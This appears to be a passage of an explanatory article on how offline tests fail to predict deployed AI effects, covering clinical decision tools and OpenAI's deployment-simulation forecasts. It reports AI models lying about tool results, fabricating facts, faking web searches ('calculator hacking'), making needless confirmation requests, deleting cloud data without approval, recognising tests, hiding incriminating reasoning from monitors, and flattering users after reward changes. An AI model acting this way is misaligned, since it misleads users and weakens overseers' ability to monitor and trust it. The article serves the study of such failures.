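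Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. The flawed-advice group's averages include the three cases where the advice was unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

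Random assignment isolates the effect of the errors. But the trial had no group without AI and did not follow the physicians over time, so it cannot show whether using the tool made them less careful. Errors in half of the cases are also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. A physician who sees one wrong recommendation in fifty might check less carefully than one who sees one in two.

The way a system presents its advice also matters. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings and colours from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage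 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of that gain may have come from the extra information about which recommendations were wrong, rather than from closer attention. Either way, a catch rate measured with one screen design may not apply to another, even if the advice is identical.

Clinicians vary a good deal in how much they defer to AI recommendations. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in them on average. The study contrasts this with Küper and colleagues' finding that 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than incorrect advice and generally preferred their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identifies ten that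 describe over-reliance or related biases. It also cites studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts, and others in which their trust collapsed after they saw the system make a mistake.

### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

Tests on written cases leave out queues, tired staff and patients who have already left the room. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool during ordinary consultations at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without it. The tool used GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during each visit and showed a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful.

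Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no difference. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, perhaps because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The estimate is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

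Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan in the officers' notes appropriate in the AI group. The reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of the encounters.

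An analyst who counted the mistakes the tool flagged in old records would therefore overestimate its benefit by assuming that officers correct every one. The hospital in the invented example had the opposite problem, because its clinicians trusted the advice too much.

The same clinic network had tried a nearly identical tool earlier in 2025, giving it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in the background and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first, in both groups, 35% to 40% of visits had at least one part that ended on a red alert, so showing the alerts was making little difference. The network then made the tool faster, coached staff and showed clinicians how their own figures compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other. Clinicians' response depended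 on how managers introduced the tool as well as on its advice.

Clinicians with the visible tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which any first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for their colleagues. Fewer of their initial entries contained the mistakes the tool checks for. This suggests that their skills improved rather than declined, at least over a few months and with the tool still running.

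Randomly assigning clinicians can isolate the effect of giving one clinician the tool while colleagues in the same building go without. If clinicians share what they learn, the comparison group benefits too and the measured difference shrinks, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. Giving everyone the tool at once might also change supervision or staffing in ways that neither group experienced.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

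When a prediction changes a patient's treatment, the outcome becomes a poor test of the prediction. In Fybish and Susnjak's two clinical examples, a mortality model can help cause the deaths it predicts, while a readmission model can help prevent the readmissions it predicts.

The following figures are invented. Each model sorts 200 patients into a high-risk group and a low-risk group of 100 each. Before deployment, doctors do not see the predictions. After deployment, they withdraw intensive treatment from patients predicted to be at high risk of death and give extra follow-up to those predicted to be at high risk of readmission. A prediction counts as correct if a high-risk patient has the event or a low-risk patient does not.

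| | Deaths, before | Deaths, after | Readmissions, before | Readmissions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 60 | 85 | 40 | 12 |
| Low-risk group | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 95 | 50 | 22 |
| Correct predictions | 75% | 87.5% | 65% | 51% |

A hospital that monitored only accuracy would keep the mortality model, which becomes more accurate while 25 more patients die. It would discard the readmission model, whose accuracy falls to little better than chance while it prevents 28 readmissions.

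Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, formalise the first case by characterising a set of models whose deployment harms some patients without reducing discrimination. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who go on to have the event. It is a standard measure of a medical model's quality, but continued good results on it do not show that the model is safe to use.

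Another common measure is calibration, or whether predicted risks match observed rates. Suppose the mortality model gave its high-risk patients a 60% chance of death, but 85% of them die after deployment. An analyst who checked calibration would notice the mismatch and would usually retrain the model on the new records. The model would then predict 85%, doctors would go on withdrawing treatment, and the prediction would stay accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best available predictor on the data its own deployment produces. New data give no reason to replace such a model, even when a different one would lead to better outcomes.

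Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. If 60% of the patients with a predicted risk of 60% die in both periods, using the model has not changed their death rate. If the model helps doctors save more of these patients, fewer than 60% die and the model is no longer well calibrated. To judge a model's benefit, a hospital has to compare patient outcomes with and without it, preferably by random assignment.

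### A warning system with little measurable effect

Some predictions are accurate but appear to change very little. For about a decade, schools in Wisconsin have received scores from a statewide early-warning system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the system ranks pupils well by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data could not rule out no effect.

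Their evidence includes a regression discontinuity, a design that works when a score determines a label. The system labels a pupil "high risk" if the predicted risk crosses a threshold. Pupils just on either side of it are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold would be evidence that the label had an effect.

This isolates the label's effect for pupils near the threshold but does not measure the effect of deploying the whole system. Teachers may look at the underlying scores as well as the labels, and pupils far above the threshold may respond differently. A school could also move a counsellor's time from unlabelled pupils to labelled ones, which would widen the gap at the threshold without helping the school as a whole.

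If teachers and pupils carry on much as before, offline checks based on records from before deployment remain a good guide to the future. But the state introduced the system to help pupils graduate, and in that case it is achieving little, however accurate its predictions are.

### Social media feeds and their users

A recommender system affects its users' choices partly by making some items more prominent than others. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video puts it where the visitor is more likely to click on it. The click then appears to confirm the prediction, although the video's position partly caused it.

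Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, tested a much larger change. Around the 2020 United States election, they randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to keep the usual algorithmic feed or to see the newest posts first for three months. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

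The feed therefore had a clear effect on behaviour and no detectable effect on attitudes. Three months may be too short for attitudes to change, and these users had already spent years with the algorithm. The experiment measured the effect of changing one person's feed while nearly everybody else kept theirs. If a platform changed every feed, publishers would probably write for the new order and users would see different posts, but a trial that randomises individuals cannot measure that response.

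The users of a medical tool include patients, and the Kenyan trial found little difference between its two groups of patients. In both groups, median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 and the median consultation took 11 minutes. Patients never saw the tool's screen, so they had little to respond to.

### Findings available before deployment

An offline check could have produced some of these results. The Polish centres could have calculated the 28.4% detection rate from their own records and tested the tool on recorded examinations. In Kenya, reviewers could have run the tool on records of past visits and judged the quality of its advice. Wisconsin could have used data on past pupils to measure how well its system ranks them.

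A platform can learn about prominence from logs if it sometimes shuffles the order of its recommendations. The logs would then include the same video in different positions, which gives off-policy evaluation the coverage it needs. They still wouldn't include how users' habits change after months under a new ranking.

The invented mortality model lies between these cases. If doctors had sometimes withheld intensive treatment from similar patients before deployment, for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival, an analyst could estimate from the logs that 85% of such patients die without it. The analyst could then predict the harm from withdrawing treatment from everyone in the high-risk group, because only the doctors' choices change and the effect of treatment stays the same. The analyst would still have to guess how often doctors will act on the score. If every patient in the logs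 had received intensive treatment, the analyst could not get the 85% figure from them either.

Records made before a tool arrived did not contain operators' reactions to it. No one could have learned from them what Polish endoscopists would later detect on days without the tool, or that Kenyan officers would fully follow only a fifth of the advice behind red alerts. The trials in which researchers planted errors could be run before a hospital adopts a tool, but they are new experiments on people rather than offline checks, and each lasted only six cases.

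## Pre-release forecasts compared with behaviour after release

A company that runs a chatbot can forecast how often a version will misbehave in real conversations, then measure the actual rate to see how wrong the forecast was. OpenAI has done this for several versions of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with real conversations between users and a model already in service. They pick a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to that point and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another language model grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.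 (Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, another of the authors, also worked on the 2024 experiments in which a model learned to exploit simulated users.)

The forecast rate of misbehaviour $c$ is $r_c(X \to Y)$, where $X$ is the new model (the candidate $\pi$ in the earlier notation) and $Y$ is the model that held the original conversations (the logging policy $\beta$). The real rate after release is $r_c(X)$. The method needs no importance weights, because the candidate writes its own replies and the grader can score them immediately. The logs therefore need to cover only the situations the new model will meet, not the replies it will give. It remains uncertain whether users will bring it similar conversations.

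The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, coding-agent traffic and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate, and the other nine mostly concern deceptive or evasive conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search.

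The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the April forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Before a release, a developer may want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI already had a test for this using "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the 20 categories, so three releases give 27 changes to predict. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

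These numbers are small, and three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, all in the extremism category. No model broke the rules on any challenging prompt there, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation predicted the right direction for nine of ten changes and the challenging prompts for seven. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts on 16. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of the larger changes.

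It can also forecast the rates themselves. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
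| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools, which includes misreporting what a tool returned, more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was for a large fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

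Across all 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is limited evidence of accuracy because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that puts the common ones above the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

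Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat last time's rates. Suppose the grader flags $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$. The forecast's score is then

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big] ,$$

which is lower when the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the hypothesis had no support ($p$-value 0.66). It came closer than last time's rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Common categories also have the most influence on the average. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, though without lying about tools it would have lost by more.

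The simulation did better against the challenging-prompts baseline, with a lower score in six of nine categories and a $p$-value of 0.047. But the team had corrected an error in this baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

### The gap between tests and use

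The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform on tests before release and how they perform in use. Changes in users are one possible cause. Another is that developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult, so failure rates on those prompts are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter failures.

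Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of conventional tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but monitors reading the model's reasoning judged that this awareness had affected its decisions more often in tests for misaligned behaviour than in simulated conversations.

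Developers can reduce both problems using only real conversations from the previous model, without knowing how users will respond to the new one.

### Imperfect copies and changed conversations

Forecasts from old conversations can fail because the simulation is a poor copy of the system that users will meet, or because the conversations themselves change. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors. They took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 regenerate its own replies in the simulation, which gives the rate $r_c(X \to X)$. The total error on a logarithmic scale is then

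$$\log\frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to Y)} = \log\frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to X)} + \log\frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X \to Y)} .$$

The first term on the right compares the real system with its copy, using the same model and the same source of conversations. The second keeps the model and the copy fixed and changes only the conversations, from those with GPT-5.2 to those with GPT-5.4.

The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the copy must account for a factor of at least eight. Changed conversations cannot fully explain the error for emotional reliance either, because the real rate was three times the forecast. In some categories, the errors from the copy and from changed conversations were in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

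Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation differed from real use mainly because it generated replies with different software from what served users. OpenAI has since removed this difference. Tools are a more lasting problem. A web search may return different results a week later, and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files or change them. The new model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, because it might cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

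For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work. The imitating model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. A judge then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

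The second term in the equation, for changed conversations, comes closest in the study to measuring the environment's response. It also includes changes that the new model did not cause, such as seasonal differences in what people ask. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more between weeks of a single deployment than between successive deployments, although OpenAI's changes to its system prompts may explain part of this. Some of the factor of 2.5 would probably have appeared without a new model. Outside changes could also have hidden part of a response by offsetting it.

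Another experiment used much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The error is surprisingly small given that the old conversations came from users of much weaker models.

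Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate where use has changed most. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, than for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, which leaves little room for that kind of work.

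### Why the formal limit does not make forecasts useless

The deployment simulation is the strongest evidence for keeping offline checks despite the formal limit. The same logs are compatible with any user response to a new model. But in the one release where Williams and colleagues separated the errors, changes in conversations shifted each category's rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. The larger errors came from the copy, which the developer can improve.

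A developer can estimate the copy's error before release by having the old model regenerate its own replies and comparing the results with its real record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this comparison for GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The error from changed conversations cannot be measured this way, because that requires conversations with the new model.

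Whether an error of this size matters depends on the limit a developer sets. If the limit for hateful replies from GPT-5.4 had been 100 in 100,000, both the forecast of 25.1 and the real rate of 39.0 would have been well below it. But with a limit of ten in 100,000 on calculator hacking, the forecast of 1.7 would have passed even though the real rate, 35.2, was more than three times the limit.

The forecasts also cover only what the model writes, because the graders score its replies and not what users do with them. In the invented hospital, a forecast like this would estimate how often the new policy gives wrong advice but not how often clinicians catch it. If users came to trust ChatGPT more and checked its answers less, fabricated facts could do more harm even if they appeared as often as forecast.

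### What the comparison leaves untested

Each simulated conversation ends after one new reply, and everything before that reply is a response to the old model. The simulation therefore doesn't show how a user would react to the new model or how that reaction would change the rest of the conversation. In experiments, this kind of feedback has made a language model's posts more toxic. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but they describe their multi-turn experiments as preliminary.

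The real conversations with GPT-5.4 developed in response to the model, so the rates compared with the forecasts already include some of its effect on users' conversations. But those conversations took place one to three weeks after release, so the rates would mostly exclude habits that form over months and any effect of those habits on the next model's training.

The four models were also closely related. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden expansion in what a model can do. People might give such a model tasks that appear nowhere in the old records. Sheahan (2026) similarly argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use.

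OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. According to the model's *Safety overview* (2026), a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the same test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the overview on the day of release, before there was any public use to compare with the forecast. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. That could make future forecasts less reliable, because graders use this reasoning to detect several kinds of deception.

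The method can't forecast most rare failures. OpenAI says the lowest rate it could practically measure in these experiments was about one case in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Developers could oversample the conversations most likely to cause the failure and then correct for the oversampling, but only if the old records contain conversations that could trigger it.

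New kinds of misbehaviour are difficult for the same reason. Williams and colleagues searched real conversations with GPT-5.4 for types they had not been tracking and found none. From this they infer, with 95% confidence, that no new type occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. The inference depends on their search finding every type that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that such a search works is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that finding is retrospective and concerns a fairly common behaviour.

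Everyone who wrote the study worked at OpenAI, and its main data are private. Outsiders can run similar simulations with WildChat, but they need OpenAI's records to check whether the forecasts were right. OpenAI itself says in the GPT-5.6 system card that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime.

The same document contains a less rigorous confirmation. For coding agents used inside the company, the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. But some of the replayed records came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's records alone.

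### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and usage, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. It completed the release on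 Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This failure happened mostly because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test exposed real users to the new model, so it was not an offline check, but it recorded whether people liked the replies, and people often like being agreed with. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the A/B test, OpenAI was therefore evaluating the model by much the same kind of user approval that had probably helped cause the problem.

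An offline check could probably have caught the updated model's sycophancy. OpenAI could have had the model write new replies in old conversations and graded them for flattery and undue agreement. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

There is much less evidence in this case that the update changed its users. The problem was clear within two days of the full release, probably too soon for new habits to explain much of it. The model's memory of earlier conversations could have created feedback, since a sycophantic exchange could influence later ones. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

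OpenAI noticed that many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of its safety work. This change made sycophancy more dangerous, but it came before the update, and OpenAI did not establish its cause. Conversations recorded in the weeks before the release would have included many such requests, whereas test prompts written a year earlier might have included very few.

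## Estimating the environment's response before release

Records made under an old policy can show how people respond to its output if that output varied for reasons unrelated to the people receiving it. An organisation can create such variation on purpose or look for cases where it arose by accident. If people's behaviour has already been drifting, it can also try to extrapolate the drift. Each approach depends on an assumption about how people respond that the records alone cannot confirm.

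### Recording and randomising predictions

In the model that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use, a person's outcome depends on their features and on the prediction they receive. The analyst wants to know

$$\mathcal{M}_Y(x,\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})\,] ,$$

which is the average outcome for people with features $x$ if somebody set their prediction to $\hat{y}$. With this function, an analyst can forecast the outcomes under a new model by substituting its predictions for the old ones. Records of a deterministic model do not generally identify the function, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which they do.

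The effect of predictions on outcomes can be estimated from old data if the old predictions contained some randomness. Suppose the outcome is $x + 0.5\hat{y}$ and the old model predicts $\hat{y} = x$ plus random noise. Among people with $x = 1$, some receive a prediction of 0.8 and others 1.2. Their average outcomes are 1.4 and 1.6, so a rise of 0.4 in the prediction raises the outcome by 0.2, which gives the correct effect of 0.5 per unit. Without the noise, the wrong formulas $1.5x$ and $1.5\hat{y}$ would also fit the data. With the noise, neither fits, because $1.5x$ gives 1.5 for both groups and $1.5\hat{y}$ gives 1.2 and 1.8.

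The noise must be wide enough that, for every person, the old model had some chance of making the prediction the new model would make. This is the coverage condition applied to predictions. Laplace noise, which organisations sometimes add to protect privacy, can take any value, so it meets the condition for every new model. Noise with a limited range only supports conclusions about models whose predictions stay close to the old ones.

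Randomising predictions can be impractical or forbidden. A lender would have to assign interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation does not currently allow. Other sources of randomness can sometimes be used instead. If the prediction affects people only through a yes-or-no decision, random variation in that decision is enough. Errors in measuring the features can also help. For example, two equally able students may get different exam scores and therefore different predictions. An analyst can use this variation only if they know how the errors behave.

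### Identifying the effect without randomness

The effect can also be identifiable if the old model was more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the old model predicts $\hat{y} = x + x^2$ with no noise. The outcome $x + 0.5\hat{y}$ then equals $1.5x + 0.5x^2$. An analyst who knows that the direct effect of $x$ is linear can infer that the $0.5x^2$ term came through the prediction, and therefore that the prediction's effect is 0.5.

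That knowledge has to come from outside the data. Suppose instead that predictions have no effect and the direct effect is itself curved, so the outcome is $x + 0.5x^2$. The same analyst would fit this perfectly as $0.5x + 0.5\hat{y}$ and report an effect of 0.5 that does not exist. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that the condition should often hold, since modern models tend to have far more capacity than the relations they describe. But developers often choose a complex model because the outcomes seem too complex for a simple one, and in those cases an analyst has little reason to assume the direct effect is simple.

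The remaining condition applies to models that sort people into categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk". A jump in outcomes at the threshold between two labels shows the label's effect on people near that threshold, as in the regression discontinuity study of Wisconsin's schools. To apply that effect to everyone, the analyst must assume that the features and the label have separate effects that add up.

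Many advice tools choose among a few recommendations, so a hospital could compare patients on either side of the point where its old tool switched from recommending one treatment to another. The hospital would learn how the change in recommendation affected patients while clinicians had the habits they formed under the old tool.

### Experiments with census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the three conditions with the US census data and simulated responses described earlier, where recording a deterministic linear model's predictions made a learning algorithm worse. They changed the old model in three ways: adding noise to its predictions, giving it squared and product terms as extra inputs, and rounding its output. In all three cases, an algorithm that used the predictions as an input was about as accurate at forecasting outcomes under a new model as one trained on data from that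 new model. The error of an algorithm without the predictions still grew as the response got stronger.

Even a little noise was enough when data were plentiful. Extra complexity helped once the old model, a small neural network, was larger than the three-unit network that generated the direct effect. With only 5,000 records, the errors grew and varied more as the new model's predictions moved further from the old model's. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using such estimates for small changes to a model and being cautious about large ones.

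In these experiments, the simulated people responded according to the additive formula that the method assumes. The results show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a response of that form, but they are not evidence that real borrowers or patients respond that way. The method also needs a record of the old model's prediction for each person. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that benchmark datasets rarely contain this, although most organisations could store it cheaply. A hospital would have to keep each recommendation as the clinician saw it, along with the treatment the patient received.

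### Testing for an effect by random assignment

Before estimating a response, an organisation may want to know whether there is one. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for predictions and outcomes that each take two values. The researcher assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by virtual coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and compares the two groups with a chi-squared test, a standard check for a difference between two proportions. The assignment must be random because a good model gives its high-risk label to people who were already more likely to have the outcome, so the groups it creates would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

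Let $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ be the outcome rates among cases that receive a prediction of 0 and of 1, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the average of the two rates. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula for the number of cases needed in each group then simplifies to

$$N = \chi^2_\delta\,\frac{2\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2} ,$$

where $\chi^2_\delta$ is the value that the test statistic must exceed, 3.841 for the usual 5% significance level. If the outcome rates are 30% and 40%, their average is 35%, so the top of the fraction is $2 \times 0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.455$ and the bottom is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Then $N = 3.841 \times 45.5$, or about 175. For rates of 30% and 32%, the same calculation gives about 4,100. A difference one fifth as large needs more than 20 times as many cases.

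Gower-Winter and Krempl present $N$ as the minimum for reliable detection, but their proof supports a weaker claim. They put the average number of outcomes in each group into the chi-squared statistic, which gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{N(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}{2\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)} ,$$

then set this equal to 3.841 and solve for $N$. With that many cases, a result exactly in line with the true rates lands on the threshold. Real results vary around the true rates and fall short of the threshold about half the time, so the test has only about even odds of detecting the effect. By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many cases:

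| Outcome rates | Cases per group for even odds | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 175 | 360 |
| 30% and 32% | 4,100 | 8,400 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl found similar odds of detection in a case study using records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which placed some recommended items at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full menswear data, position had a statistically significant but tiny effect on clicks, with a phi coefficient (a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no variables) of 0.004. According to the formula, detecting an effect of that size requires about 120,000 cases per group. In repeated samples of 100,000, the test detected it 52% of the time.

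### What a test result can support

A statistically significant result means there is probably some effect, but certifying a policy requires knowing how large the effect could be. If two groups of 175 cases have outcome rates of about 30% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 20 percentage points. An organisation that could tolerate an effect of up to five points would still not know whether the policy was safe.

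A negative result does not rule out an influence. In the womenswear data the test found no significant effect, and Gower-Winter and Krempl describe that setting as one where predictions do not influence outcomes. But an effect too small for the test to detect would produce the same result, as would effects that cancel out. For example, if a high-risk label raised the outcome rate by ten percentage points for half the patients and lowered it by ten for the rest, the group averages would be equal however many patients took part. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can miss effects that differ between people.

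Gower-Winter and Krempl call the method offline because it runs during data collection, before anyone trains or deploys a model. But it intervenes on real people, who receive randomly chosen predictions and bear the consequences. In one of their examples, a prediction decides whether a patient gets palliative or curative care. Running the test there would mean withholding curative treatment at random, including from patients it would save. Replaying logged cases through a model is also called offline, but it carries no such risk. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that randomized experiments like this can be unethical. They suggest that if a subtle effect would take too many interventions to detect, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all unless another method can find the effect.

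Waiting until after deployment has its own problems. They compared their test with a method that watches for changes in a deployed model's true positive rate, the share of real positives it identifies. In the simulated settings for this comparison, only wrong predictions altered outcomes, so an accurate model produced few of the cases that could reveal an effect. The random-assignment test detected effects more consistently with a tenth of the data. (Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild the rival method from a written description, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to it.)

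*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes an earlier method for detecting whether predictions affect which cases arrive later. The algorithm divides cases into groups by the value of a feature, like the squares of a checkerboard, and gives every case in a group the same prediction. After a set period, it swaps the predictions. If cases become more common wherever the algorithm makes a particular prediction, that prediction is probably attracting them. Because each pattern stays in place for a whole period, the method can detect some delayed responses. But the checkerboard is itself a strange policy, so people may respond differently to a sensible candidate.

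### Forecasting the drift of a running robot

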